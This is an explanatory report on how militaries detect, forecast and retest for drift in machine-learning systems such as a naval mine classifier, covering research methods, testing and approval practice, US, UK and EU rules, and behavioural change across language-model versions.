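weed: 50% / 20% = 2.5

sand: 50% / 80% = 0.625

Each group then counts as 5,000 contacts. The method can change the proportions in the archive but can't supply images of a seabed that the navy has never surveyed.

Li and colleagues compared DDG-DA with regular retraining that weighted all recent data equally. With the same type of model, DDG-DA reduced the average error by 14% for both electricity demand and sunlight. It also beat a random forest that updates itself when it detects drift, by 6% for electricity demand and 11% for sunlight. The second comparison changed both the type of model and the method of adaptation, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from forecasting drift.

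Across seven types of model, DDG-DA reduced the error in predicting electricity demand by between 2% and 14% compared with regular retraining. With one kind of neural network, the simpler method of giving recent data more weight achieved 63% of DDG-DA's gain on electricity and 95% on sunlight. A navy could try that method first for steady drift, but it would be the wrong choice for seasonal drift, because in June the most recent images show a nearly bare seabed and the useful ones are from the previous August.

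Li and colleagues also tested four artificial datasets in which the relation between inputs and answers changed suddenly and at random. On these datasets, DDG-DA lost its advantage and gave unstable results, as expected of a method that relies on patterns in past changes.

*Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Zhao and Shen, 2024) addresses a problem similar to the navy's late labels. A forecast of the next day's electricity use can't be scored until that day is over. To measure the effect of this delay, Zhao and Shen updated models either on the latest example whose outcome was already available or on a newer one whose outcome would not yet be known in practice. The models updated on available outcomes had about twice the error of the others.

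The Proceed system first updates the model on the latest example with a known answer. It then summarises that example and the current input as two short lists of numbers and subtracts one from the other. A small network converts the difference into adjustments to the model's parameters. This network was trained on pairs of examples drawn from shuffled historical data, which gave it many artificial changes to learn from. The system makes its prediction with the adjusted model, discards the adjustments and repeats the process for the next input.

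On five public datasets, Proceed reduced the average error by 21.9% compared with models that were never updated, and by 10.9% compared with existing methods of continuous updating. Ordinary updating accounts for much of the 21.9% reduction. When Zhao and Shen removed the predictive step but kept the ordinary updates, the error rose by 4.9% with one model and 7.3% with another.

Proceed is another borderline case, because it responds to an input that has already arrived but changes the model before anyone has measured an error. It uses changes in the inputs to infer how the right answers have changed. That could help with weed or a dimming sonar, but not with a new mine that looks exactly like a familiar rock.

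### Forecasting the next model

Other researchers try to forecast the model itself. *FreKoo++* (2026) defines the task as learning from dated batches of past data, then generating a model's parameters for a chosen future date without any data from that date. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) keeps models from several past periods and averages their parameters, using a forecast of how much each model should count.

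A model may have billions of parameters, and a separate forecast for each would need an enormous second model. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, reduce the task with a method called LoTiC:

parameters at time *t* = original parameters + *B* × *F*(*t*) × *A*

*B* and *A* are fixed tables of numbers. *F*(*t*) is a much smaller table that changes over time, so the software only has to learn how *F* has been changing and continue the pattern.

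In one test, a model had to separate two crescents of points that rotated by 18 degrees at each step. It trained on the first 15 steps and was tested on the next five. LoTiC's error was 0.6%, compared with 11.8% for an earlier method of forecasting parameters. A steady rotation suits LoTiC well because its standard version assumes smooth, regular change.

LoTiC did best in 14 of 15 comparisons, but the size of the gain varied widely on real data. On the school portraits, its error was 21% to 38% lower than that of the best alternative. When the largest model sorted news headlines by topic, the error fell only from 19.3% to 19.0%. When the same model sorted scientific papers by title, ordinary retraining on each new batch did slightly better, with an error of 41.8% against LoTiC's 42.6%. The averaging method did worse on the portraits than a model trained once on all the past data.

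*Temporal Generalization* is more pessimistic. The study tested several ways of combining or extending past models on news, scientific papers, satellite images and portraits. None consistently beat simply using the latest model. One method continued the most recent change in the parameters:

future parameters = current parameters + *α* × (current parameters − previous parameters)

With *α* = 1, the next change is the same size as the last one. The researchers then chose *α* using future data, which gave this method an unfair advantage. On a news-summarising task, the best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative. A negative value moves the parameters back towards their earlier values.

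The two studies set different conditions. *Temporal Generalization* gave its forecasting methods only the saved models, while Cai and colleagues could train on all the dated examples, and LoTiC did not yet exist when the earlier study appeared. Even so, a navy has good reason to forecast weed, ice or sonar sensitivity instead of parameters. A survey officer can check a weed forecast against last year's chart and object if it looks wrong, which nobody can do with a forecast of 100 million parameters. Forecasting these conditions also fits the conclusion of *Temporal Generalization* that progress depends on finding and stating reasonable assumptions about how the data change.

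### Testing a model in conditions that have not arrived

Engineers can simulate a forecast condition and see whether the current model copes. Sonar ageing is a simple example. Suppose a sonar loses half a decibel of sensitivity each month. Engineers reduce the strength of the echoes in labelled archive images by one decibel at a time, and find that the classifier meets its requirement until the loss reaches 4 decibels. The sonar will get there in:

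4 / 0.5 = 8 months

The navy can schedule a recalibration for month six without changing the classifier. The simulation has to include noise as well as dimming, because an old sonar may lose faint echoes altogether.

Combinations of conditions are harder to test because there are too many to simulate them all. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) recommends combinatorial testing, which chooses runs so that every combination of a few settings appears at least once. For the ten conditions in the earlier example, about 15 runs can include every pair of settings, which would take 45 minutes instead of 123 days. These runs can still miss failures that need three or more settings at once, and covering those takes more runs. Research cited in that report found that combinations of six or fewer settings account for most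 failures in software. A classifier can also get gradually worse without failing outright, so each run needs enough images to measure its accuracy.

Another technique in the report, metamorphic testing, works without correct labels. Testers change an input in a way that should not affect the answer, then check that it doesn't. For example, they could take unlabelled sonar images from the coast where a ship is heading and make each one slightly dimmer. If the classifier calls a contact a rock in one version and a mine in the other, at least one answer is wrong. A classifier that gives the same wrong answer both times passes the test, so this method can find weaknesses but can't show that the classifier is accurate.

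The software described by Guerneve and colleagues, which inserts simulated objects into real sonar images, could serve the same purpose. If an ally has already surveyed the destination, engineers can add simulated mines to the survey images and, before the ship sails, count how many the classifier finds.

### Training for a theatre and narrowing the envelope

If the tests show that the current model will do badly, the navy can train another one in advance. Survey and intelligence officers first list the seabeds, water conditions and mine types they expect. Engineers search the archive for similar places and fill gaps with simulated mines on real images of the local seabed. They train a version for the theatre, test it on real images kept out of training, and load it beside the existing model. When the ship arrives, divers check a sample of contacts before anyone relies on the new version.

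The potential benefit of advance training is large, because a model can lose much of its accuracy in a new place, as the land-mine detectors trained in Italy did. Advance training would recover more of that loss if the prepared images closely matched the new place. A classifier trained on simulated mines may learn to recognise them by flaws in the simulation that real mines don't have.

Preparing models for six theatres at once multiplies the work. Training them may need only more computing time, but each model also needs labelled images, tests and approval, and becomes out of date when the navy changes its sonar. It may be better to finish models for the two most likely theatres and only collect images for the other four.

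The easiest predictive measure is to narrow the operating envelope before conditions change. If forecasters expect a storm on Thursday, the navy can decide on Wednesday to disregard the classifier's "harmless" labels in shallow water until a new survey shows how the storm has changed the seabed. The rule that stopped NASA's simulated taxiing system at 2.30 p.m. works the same way, because the clock triggers it whether or not a shadow has appeared.

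Narrowing the envelope needs no training data, and a commander can reverse it in minutes. However, analysts have to spend time checking the contacts in shallow water even if the storm turns away.

### When preparing is worth the cost

Let *p* be the chance that the drift occurs, *L* the loss that preparation would avoid, and *C* the cost of preparing. Preparation is worthwhile when:

*p* × *L* > *C*

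If preparing costs 1 and avoids a loss of 5, it is worthwhile only if the chance of drift is above 1/5, or 20%. The avoidable loss, *L*, should include the emergency retraining that the navy would otherwise have to pay for, but not any harm that would happen despite the preparation. If a prepared model would prevent only 60% of the loss of 5, *L* is 3 and the threshold rises to 33%.

False alarms make any given warning less likely to be right. If harmful drift occurs in 10 of every 100 months and a forecaster warns of eight of those ten, the total cost depends on how often the forecaster also gives warnings in the 90 quiet months.

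| Policy | Months in which the navy prepares | Unprepared drifts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Always prepare | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Follow warnings, false in 20% of quiet months | 26 | 2 | 36 |
| Follow warnings, false in 40% of quiet months | 44 | 2 | 54 |

Both forecasters catch 8 real drifts, but the better one issues 26 warnings and the worse one issues 44. The better forecaster's warnings are therefore right 31% of the time, which is above the 20% threshold. The worse one's are right only 18% of the time, so the navy would do better to ignore them. A navy that checks only the share of drifts caught would miss this difference.

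A false forecast does more damage if the prepared model is worse than the old one in ordinary conditions. If *H* is that damage, the rule becomes:

*p* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

With *H* = 1, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. The navy can avoid most of this damage by preparing when the forecast arrives but switching models only when an instrument confirms the conditions. An echo sounder that detects weed can trigger the switch within minutes, so the ship loses little by waiting.

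*When to retrain a machine learning model* tests a more elaborate version of this comparison. Its method uses the error rates of past models in later periods to forecast how often the current model and a possible new one would be wrong. It retrains only if the new model's forecast error plus the cost of retraining is lower than the current model's forecast error. Because the forecasts are uncertain, it compares near-worst outcomes, at the 95th percentile, instead of averages.

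In one test, models predicted whether electricity prices would rise or fall, and each approach received a total penalty for errors and retraining. When one retrain carried the same penalty as ten extra percentage points of error for one period, the predictive method retrained 2.5 times on average and its total penalty was 2.24. A drift detector retrained about once, and its total was at least 2.39. When the retraining penalty was nine times as large, the predictive method almost never retrained and its total was 2.69, while the drift detector still retrained about once and its total was at least 3.27. With perfect knowledge of the future, the total would have been 1.93 in the first case and 2.68 in the second. The predictive method had the lowest total penalty, averaged over a range of retraining penalties, on six of seven datasets.

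The method typically started with models and data from about seven past periods. That is few by commercial standards, but a navy would need enough labels from every period to measure how each model performed. It would also have to express a missed mine and a week of engineers' time in the same units, which is a judgement no formula can make. Staff can use the rule to see how much that judgement matters. If they disagree about whether *L* is 5 or 50, the threshold is between 2% and 20%, so a 30% chance of drift justifies preparing either way.

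### The case for each approach

Opponents are the main reason to doubt forecasts. A minelayer who wants to defeat the classifier has a strong incentive to act in ways the archive does not predict, and DDG-DA's poor results on random changes suggest that a method trained on past patterns would then perform poorly. A forecast can even help the opponent if it leads the navy to assign its divers and analysts to the wrong threat.

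Much of the drift that a mine hunter encounters is unrelated to the opponent. Weed grows in summer, sonars lose sensitivity and commanders order ships to move. Preparing for these changes frees more people to deal with unforeseen ones.

| Cause of change | What the navy knows beforehand | Possible preparation | What still needs patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal weed | Usual dates and places | Train in spring on last summer's images | Weed unlike that of earlier years |
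| Move to another coast | Sailing date and charts | Train and test a model for the theatre | Seabeds missing from the charts |
| Ageing sonar | Usual loss of sensitivity | Recalibrate before the limit | Sudden faults |
| New sonar firmware | Installation date | Run the classifier on images from a trial copy | Faults that appear only at sea |
| Disguised mines | Perhaps an intelligence report | Send more contacts to divers | Nearly everything else |

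Supporters of patching can also point out that it uses real evidence. Engineers who retrain on images from the channel know that the weed exists and what it looks like on their sonar. A prepared model may be based on simulated images, an old survey or a guess about enemy plans. If the forecast is wrong, the navy has tested a model for conditions that no ship will encounter.

In mine hunting, however, the real-world evidence that a classifier has degraded may be an explosion. If a channel holds 20 mines, a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80% raises the number missed from two to four, and a ship may hit one of them before a diver finds it. This is a strong objection to waiting for observed failures. It is a weaker objection to patching after observed drift, because a monitor can detect weed, and analysts can label a sample of images, before anything goes wrong.

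Disguised mines are difficult for both approaches until somebody captures one. Engineers can then record the casing with their own sonar and retrain the model, which is a reactive patch for the first channel but prepares the model before the navy meets the same type elsewhere.

A sensible approach is therefore to prepare for changes whose cause and rough date are known, and to keep a fast patching process for everything else. Preparation also speeds up patching, since a navy that already has labelled images of weed and a tested training process can skip some of the steps that cause the loop delay.

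### How far prediction has been tested in defence

The experiments with the clearest gains used data on electricity, sunlight, traffic and weather, as well as portraits and text. These data are dated, the correct answers eventually become available, and the people who produce the data are not trying to fool the model. Electricity demand also repeats every day and every week, which gives a forecasting method hundreds of cycles to learn from, whereas a navy that has surveyed a channel for five years has data from only five summers.

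The carrier-deck system by Goodman and colleagues includes a component that generates likely future images and simulates how the whole system would perform on them. A second component would then estimate when the system is likely to fail. The researchers left experiments on both components for later. Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Virginia Tech's National Security Institute found plenty of research on testing models in isolation and much less on testing them after deployment.

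Project AMMO's faster updates would help with both preparation and patching, but the published figures do not show whether a model trained before deployment finds more mines on arrival. The closest example of advance training in the public accounts is Thomas Robinson's hypothetical case of preparing drones for Iranian mines.

A navy could test the claim on its own archive without sending a drone to sea. Engineers would hide the last two years of surveys and use the earlier ones to prepare a model for each hidden month. They would then compare the share of mines these models find with the shares found by the old model left unchanged and by a model patched after a realistic delay of 11 days. The test should include months in which the opponent introduced a new mine, since leaving them out would make forecasting look better than it is.

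## Testing and approving a changed model

Before a new or patched classifier replaces the old one, someone has to decide that it is safe to use. For safety purposes, the new version is a new item, even if it has the same name, design and size as the old one.

When programmers fix a bug in ordinary software, they change a few lines of code and can usually trace which functions depend on those lines. Retraining can alter every parameter, and testers can't tell from the new values which contacts will get a different label. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the images. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, the US manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, tells testers to allow for randomness "potentially resulting in different models for the same set of training inputs".

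A small change in the overall score can conceal many changes underneath. Suppose the old version labels 1,840 of 2,000 test contacts correctly (92%) and the new one labels 1,870 correctly (93.5%). The new version may have corrected 90 of the old errors and made 60 new ones. Only those 150 contacts help to show which version is better:

(90 − 60) / √(90 + 60) = 2.4

If the versions were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time, so the new version is very probably better on contacts like these. But it gets 60 contacts wrong that the old version got right, and the old version's good record is no evidence that the navy can rely on the new one for those contacts.

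### Regression tests and a rare mine

A regression test repeats old tests on a new version to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. For the mine classifier, that means testing it again on sand after retraining it on weed. Testers have to break the results down by mine type, as this invented example shows.

| Mine type | Mines in the test | Old version finds | New version finds |
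|---|---|---|---|
| Large cylinder | 700 | 637 (91%) | 665 (95%) |
| Cone | 250 | 225 (90%) | 235 (94%) |
| Small wedge | 50 | 45 (90%) | 30 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 907 (90.7%) | 930 (93.0%) |

The new version misses 20 wedges where the old version missed five, perhaps because the new training images came from a coast with no wedges. An official who saw only the bottom row would still approve it. Wedges make up only 5% of the test, so a fall of 30 percentage points on them lowers the average by only 1.5 points, and the gains on common mines outweigh that. An enemy who noticed would lay only wedges, and the classifier would then find 60% of the mines.

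Testers can prevent this by setting a pass mark for every mine type on every kind of seabed, but finding enough examples is difficult. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier finds at least 90% of wedges, testers need 29 wedges if it finds them all, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. If it misses one, they need 46. With only ten wedges, a perfect score shows only that the true rate is at least 74%, at the same confidence level. Testers can add simulated wedges, but these are weaker evidence than real ones.

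A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers submit 20 versions that are all truly 90% accurate, and testers score each on the same 400 images, the highest score will probably be nearly 93% by luck alone. The manual keeps an independent test set away from developers, but they can still exploit it unintentionally if they learn every score and put forward only the highest-scoring version. Testers should therefore limit the number of attempts or keep some images for a single final test.

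Tests on the new conditions need images from the edge of the envelope as well as the middle. If the navy wants to approve the classifier for thin weed, testers should also include thick weed and check that the monitor withdraws the labels there. They also have to test the software around the model. For example, the drone might send analysts every contact with a confidence below 0.7. If the old version scored 200 contacts in a survey below that threshold, and the new version is generally more confident and scores only 80 below it, analysts will see far fewer of the model's mistakes, even though the threshold hasn't changed.

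### Shadow running and staged release

Shadow running means running the new model beside the old one on live data while the crew continue to act only on the old model's labels. This exposes the new model to real sonar noise, odd clutter and whatever else the test set lacks.

The comparison also saves labelling. If the two versions disagree on 60 of 2,000 contacts, analysts can examine those 60 in five hours, instead of the roughly 167 needed for the whole survey. If the new version is correct on 42 of them and the old version on the other 18, the new one is ahead by 24 contacts, or 1.2 percentage points. This comparison leaves out every contact that both versions mislabel, so it can't show that either is good enough.

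A short trial also won't reveal much about rare mines. If one mine in 50 is a wedge and a survey typically covers 20 mines, there is a 13% chance of encountering no wedges in five surveys, and encountering just one would prove little.

Some effects of a new model appear only when it has control. If the drone makes a second pass over contacts that the old version marks as doubtful, the shadow version gets second images of those contacts, but not of any others that it would have marked. A drone without enough computing power to run both models can save its raw sonar data for a comparison ashore, but that comparison has the same limitation.

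A staged release first puts the new version in control of a small part of the fleet. Suppose ten drones each meet 20 mines in a week, and a fault in the new version lowers the detection rate from 90% to 80%. Releasing that version to all ten drones would raise the expected number of missed mines from 20 to 40, while releasing it to one drone would raise the number to 22.

A small first stage gives weaker evidence. One drone that finds 16 mines out of 20 instead of 18 may just have been unlucky, and in an ordinary channel nobody would know the true number of mines. The first stage should therefore take place where that number is known or will be checked, such as a practice field of dummy mines or a channel that divers are going to check regardless. The navy should write down beforehand how many misses will stop the release, because people waiting for an update find it easy to explain misses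 away.

### Rollback and the safety argument

The manual's safeguards for fielded systems include "capabilities to revert to prior versions or safer modes if problematic performance occurs". If the crew installed new sonar firmware in the same week as the new model, restoring only the old classifier would create an untested combination, because that classifier has never processed images from the new firmware. Officials should therefore approve a rollback to a named set of model, monitor limits and firmware. If that set no longer exists, the safer mode is to send contacts to analysts. A crew should also rehearse and time the rollback on one drone before the fleet depends on it.

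Next, engineers update the safety argument. They go through its claims and ask which of them rest on evidence about the old version.

| Claim | Evidence for the old version | What the new version needs |
|---|---|---|
| The drone surfaces when its battery runs low | Test of the battery software | Nothing, if the classifier uses no more power than before |
| The classifier finds at least 90% of each mine type on sand | Test on 1,000 mines | The same test again |
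| The monitor withdraws labels outside the envelope | Test with the old limits | A test with the new limits |
| Analysts can check every contact they receive | 40 contacts per survey | A new count and a timed trial |
| The crew know where the classifier is weak | Briefing on the old version | A new briefing |

A navy doesn't have to repeat every test after a model update if engineers correctly identify what the update doesn't change. A larger network might drain the battery faster, for example, and then any claim that depends on battery life would need a new test, even if it had seemed unrelated to the update.

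### When operators don't know what changed

Analysts who work with a classifier for months learn where it tends to be wrong. After an update, that knowledge may be out of date, so the analysts and the classifier together can become less accurate even if the new model is more accurate on its own.

In the earlier example, the old classifier found 69 of the 75 mines on sand and 15 of the 25 in weed. Analysts then checked every contact in weed and found 23 of the 25 mines there, which raised the total from 84 to 92, above the required 90.

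If a new version finds 66 mines on sand and 22 in weed, its own total rises from 84 to 88. But if nobody tells the analysts about the change, they go on checking the weed, where they find 23, and accept the classifier's labels on sand. The combined total falls to 89, and the navy no longer meets its requirement. If the analysts had known, they could have checked the sand instead. Finding the same 92% of mines there would bring the total to 69 plus 22, or 91, although the work would take longer because more of the contacts lie on sand.

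The manual treats users as part of the system. Operational testers must evaluate "the degree to which the user can predict and interpret actions" of the system, including when it leaves its expected envelope. They must also evaluate the instructions users receive and the user's ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". None of these provisions explicitly requires anyone to tell operators how an updated model differs from the previous one.

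A useful notice would fit on a page. It would list where the new version does better and worse, a few contacts that the two versions label differently, and which labels analysts should double-check. "Improved accuracy" doesn't help an analyst decide which of 300 contacts to examine first. Showing the version number on the analyst's screen also matters during a staged release, when two drones in the same channel may be running different versions with different weaknesses.

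If a model is updated every week, the crew may never learn how any version behaves. A navy might reasonably release small improvements together once a quarter and send out urgent fixes immediately.

### What the rules require

The US manual has the most detailed provisions on drift and retesting, which apply throughout a system's service life:

- Testers must support the evaluation of changes in effectiveness, such as those "caused by intentional model updates or model drift".
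- The programme manager must write a plan for the period after deployment, including "the criteria that will trigger OT&E, LFT&E, and reporting". These abbreviations stand for operational testing and for live-fire testing, which examines whether a system can survive and destroy targets.
- The test strategy must contain "a system monitoring plan" for spotting and dealing with "changes to design or environment" that could call for more tests.
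- Test plans must "clarify when, how, and how often models are trained" and identify "the required testing, regression, and validation processes".
- Test plans must also identify what has changed in the system's performance and "how those changes relate to prior testing".
- Test organisations must "enable timely detection of data drift".

The manual does not specify how large a change must be to trigger a test. Each programme decides, which makes sense because losing one percentage point of performance matters more in a mine hunter than in software that sorts spare parts. But this also lets a programme under pressure set a lenient limit. The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

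It took effect on 9 December 2024 and has no end date, so it remains in force unless the Pentagon withdraws or replaces it. It could be revised, because a January 2026 strategy requires the Pentagon's AI office to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy's orders.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapons, covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems" from design and testing through to purchase and use. It probably doesn't cover a drone that only finds mines, but it would cover one that also chose and attacked a target. According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in an AI policy database, the directive requires testing and an ability for people to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. The directive also requires that any change made after a weapon has passed its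 initial operational test go through verification and testing, including a software regression test, to confirm that critical safety features still work as well as before.

The directive dates from 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, said at a briefing that month that the department must "reissue, update or cancel directives" every ten years (Breaking Defense, 2023), which gives this one until January 2033. Horowitz added that the directive does not cover early laboratory research. The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons were evidently still in use in July 2026, when Tan argued for updating them in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

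Britain's equivalent is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It applies to all defence projects that include AI, and has separate passages on verifying models and on using and modifying them. It uses "must" for "a compulsory requirement" and "should" for "recommended good practice". Each organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer.

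The cover note calls the document "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet meet a requirement are supposed to "understand the risk and plan a route to compliance". A British project can therefore comply formally while some of the required evidence is missing. The ministry promises a review at least every two years. Version 1.1 is from November 2024, so a review was due by November 2026 and a newer version may replace it.

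The European Defence Agency's white paper of May 2025, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, advises member states and their suppliers but cannot oblige any of them to monitor or retest a model. A European navy that wants binding rules has to write them itself or put them into its contracts.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise planned changes to a device in advance instead of reviewing every update. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application. Changes outside the plan generally go through the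 usual review. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

A plan for the mine classifier might allow engineers to retrain it on new images of known mine types, using the same sonar and network design, as long as every version passes the regression tests. It would not allow them to add a new type of mine, change the sonar, raise the speed limit or let the classifier's label set off an explosive charge. Those changes would need a full operational test.

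The main advantage is time. In the earlier example, testing took three days of the eleven-day loop delay. If every update needed a 30-day trial at sea instead, the delay would be 38 days. The old model, which began at 92% and lost a percentage point a day, would fall to 54% by then if the decline continued. Full retesting each time can therefore leave a bad model in service longer, unless analysts take over its work.

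Full retesting has a better chance of catching surprises because testers look at the whole system, not just the predicted changes. It also prevents small losses from accumulating. If a plan lets each new version lose up to one percentage point against the previous version, a classifier that starts at 92% can fall to 88% after four permitted updates. The plan should therefore set a fixed minimum of 90% for each mine type and compare every version with the first approved version as well as the latest.

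The medical analogy is weaker where there is an opponent, because a minelayer can study what the navy misses and redesign the mine. A plan covers only the threats known when it was written, so it needs an expiry date and should be suspended early if a new type of mine is captured. Approval may also be less independent in defence. The FDA does not build or sell the devices it reviews, but the official who approves a defence plan may work for the service that wants the update.

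The US manual combines parts of both approaches. Its trigger criteria set out in advance which changes need a new test, but it does not give developers standing permission to release the rest. The National Academies committee wanted an operational test for every substantive update to a system that can lead to lethal effects. A change plan could define "substantive" in advance, when nobody is waiting for a particular model. Advance approval of routine retraining looks better for a mine classifier, provided the navy has enough labelled mines of each type for meaningful regression tests. The committee's stricter rule is easier to defend for a weapon that attacks people, because an analyst can't correct a mistake afterwards.

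### The cases for speed and for independent testing

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made the most prominent case for speed. "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle," he said in a November 2025 speech quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, and "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon would accept more failures in its purchasing so that troops face fewer dangers from old or missing equipment. The Pentagon's AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), says on its website that it is "taking calculated risks". In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, its acting deputy head, Andrew Mapes, welcomed the office's move under the Pentagon's chief technology officer as an opportunity to "move much more quickly". Some analysts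 had warned that the move could sideline AI work.

Drift makes this argument stronger for models than for most equipment. As the seabed changes, a classifier may miss more mines with each week that its replacement spends in testing, whereas the same change doesn't make a ship's gun less accurate.

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, has argued for keeping testers independent. When Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's test office in 2025, Reed called the move "reckless and damaging" and warned that troops could end up with untested systems. A model's developers know it best, but they have a deadline to meet and a reputation to protect, so they may settle for a convenient test. In the example of the rare mine, a developer could report the 93.0% in good faith, since it is true, and it takes someone with a different interest to ask about the wedges.

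Relying on operators to find problems works for software that crashes, but it works badly for missed mines, which operators may not hear about until they explode. Supporters of speed can also object that the traditional process is too slow. A better way to reduce the delay is for independent testers to work alongside developers instead of waiting for a finished product. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended involving testers from the start in a review of weapons testing, with repeated rounds of testing and regular input from users. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly with five, and rejected one.

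The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI also stated that trustworthy systems would overcome hesitation and so speed up adoption, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. A crew misled by one update will probably be slower to use the next.

Much of the dispute is about who does the testing. A computer runs a regression test in a few hours, and under the manual, test organisations should automate as much as they can and testing must "keep pace with the development cadence of the AI model". If Project AMMO can update a classifier in six days, independent testers need images, computers and staff ready before the new version arrives.

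### Who is available to check

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the independent Pentagon test office that issued the manual, lost most of its civilian staff in 2025. Defense News reports that Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and that the number later recovered to 45. Naval warfare had 15 posts in May 2025, six in June and eight in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The reorganisation also abolished the directorate for policy and emerging technologies, which is unlikely to make it easier to extend the manual to newer kinds of AI.

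The number of programmes on the office's oversight list dropped from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. The office still has nearly four programmes per authorised post, compared with about two before the cuts. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. The list included only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route for new capabilities. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". GAO identified a risk of undocumented faults in weapons but no confirmed case of one reaching troops.

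The office for responsible AI is much smaller. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to GAO's October review, as reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring, according to *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026). At the time the department counted 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person in post, and officials said the true number was probably higher. The office mainly supplies policy, tools and advice, which the armed services are responsible for applying, so the vacancies don't reduce testing in proportion, but they leave few people to answer a navy team's questions about its monitoring plan.

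GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in summer 2025, each about one AI project. Seven respondents said that somebody would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Ten projects can't represent the whole department, and the three systems in doubt may still be monitored. But those three respondents had probably not seen a monitoring plan, which the manual requires for the systems it covers. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) reports that officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

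Whether the government can retest a model also depends on what it bought. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies, including four purchases by the Pentagon, along with 44 contracts and agreements. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from these purchases, such as which contract terms on data rights or testing had worked. GAO recommended that they start, and all four agreed.

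Whether a navy can run a regression test depends on those terms. The manual tells testers to help shape contracts so that they can get the developer's training data, models and training methods. If a contract provides only a finished classifier and the supplier sends a new version every month, the navy can see that the classifier's labels have changed but not which images the supplier added or removed. The navy can still run its own test set if it has one. A team that negotiated good terms could help the next team avoid this problem, but only if someone records the terms and passes them on.

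## Monitoring language models supplied by outside companies

A navy can retrain a mine classifier that it owns, but armed forces generally buy access to large language models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These models learn from huge amounts of text to answer written requests. Officers planning mine clearance might use one to summarise a week of survey logs or draft a plan for clearing a channel.

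Officers usually can't retrain a language model supplied by an outside company, and the supplier may replace it with a new version. They also have no single right answer to compare its output with, because two good officers would summarise the same logs differently. But they can limit the tasks they give the model, rewrite its instructions, correct the documents it draws on, or switch to another supplier.

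### What can change

| Change | Example | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Summaries stop mentioning how uncertain each position is | Rerun a fixed set of tasks with the same instructions and documents |
| Instructions | An engineer adds "keep it short", and the warnings disappear | Run the old and new instructions on one version |
| Source documents | The folder still holds last month's chart | Keep the requests fixed and swap the documents |
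| Requests | Staff who used to ask for summaries start asking for route plans | Count each type of request every week |

New kinds of request are input drift. A new document can change the right answer to an old question, for example when a survey finds a mine in a channel that was clear last week. A new version of the model is strictly neither of these, because the model changes while the data and the right answers stay the same. Researchers still call this behavioural drift, and it causes the same problem for the user, whose test results no longer describe the model in service.

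### How much behaviour changes between versions

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 900 public test questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant.

| Type of question | GPT-5.4 to 5.5: average score | Reliably worse | GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol: average score | Reliably worse |
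|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 5.0% | +1.4 points | 4.4% |
| Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 6.0% | −4.1 points | 15.0% |
| Following instructions | +1.9 points | 8.3% | −3.9 points | 13.3% |

All three averages rose with GPT-5.5, but accuracy fell reliably on at least one question in 20 of each type. The researchers chose tests on which the models scored neither near perfect nor very poorly, so such declines may be less common in routine office work. On the knowledge test's four military science questions, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 27.0% and then rose to 43.0%. Four questions are too few to show a trend, so a navy has good reason to write its own test.

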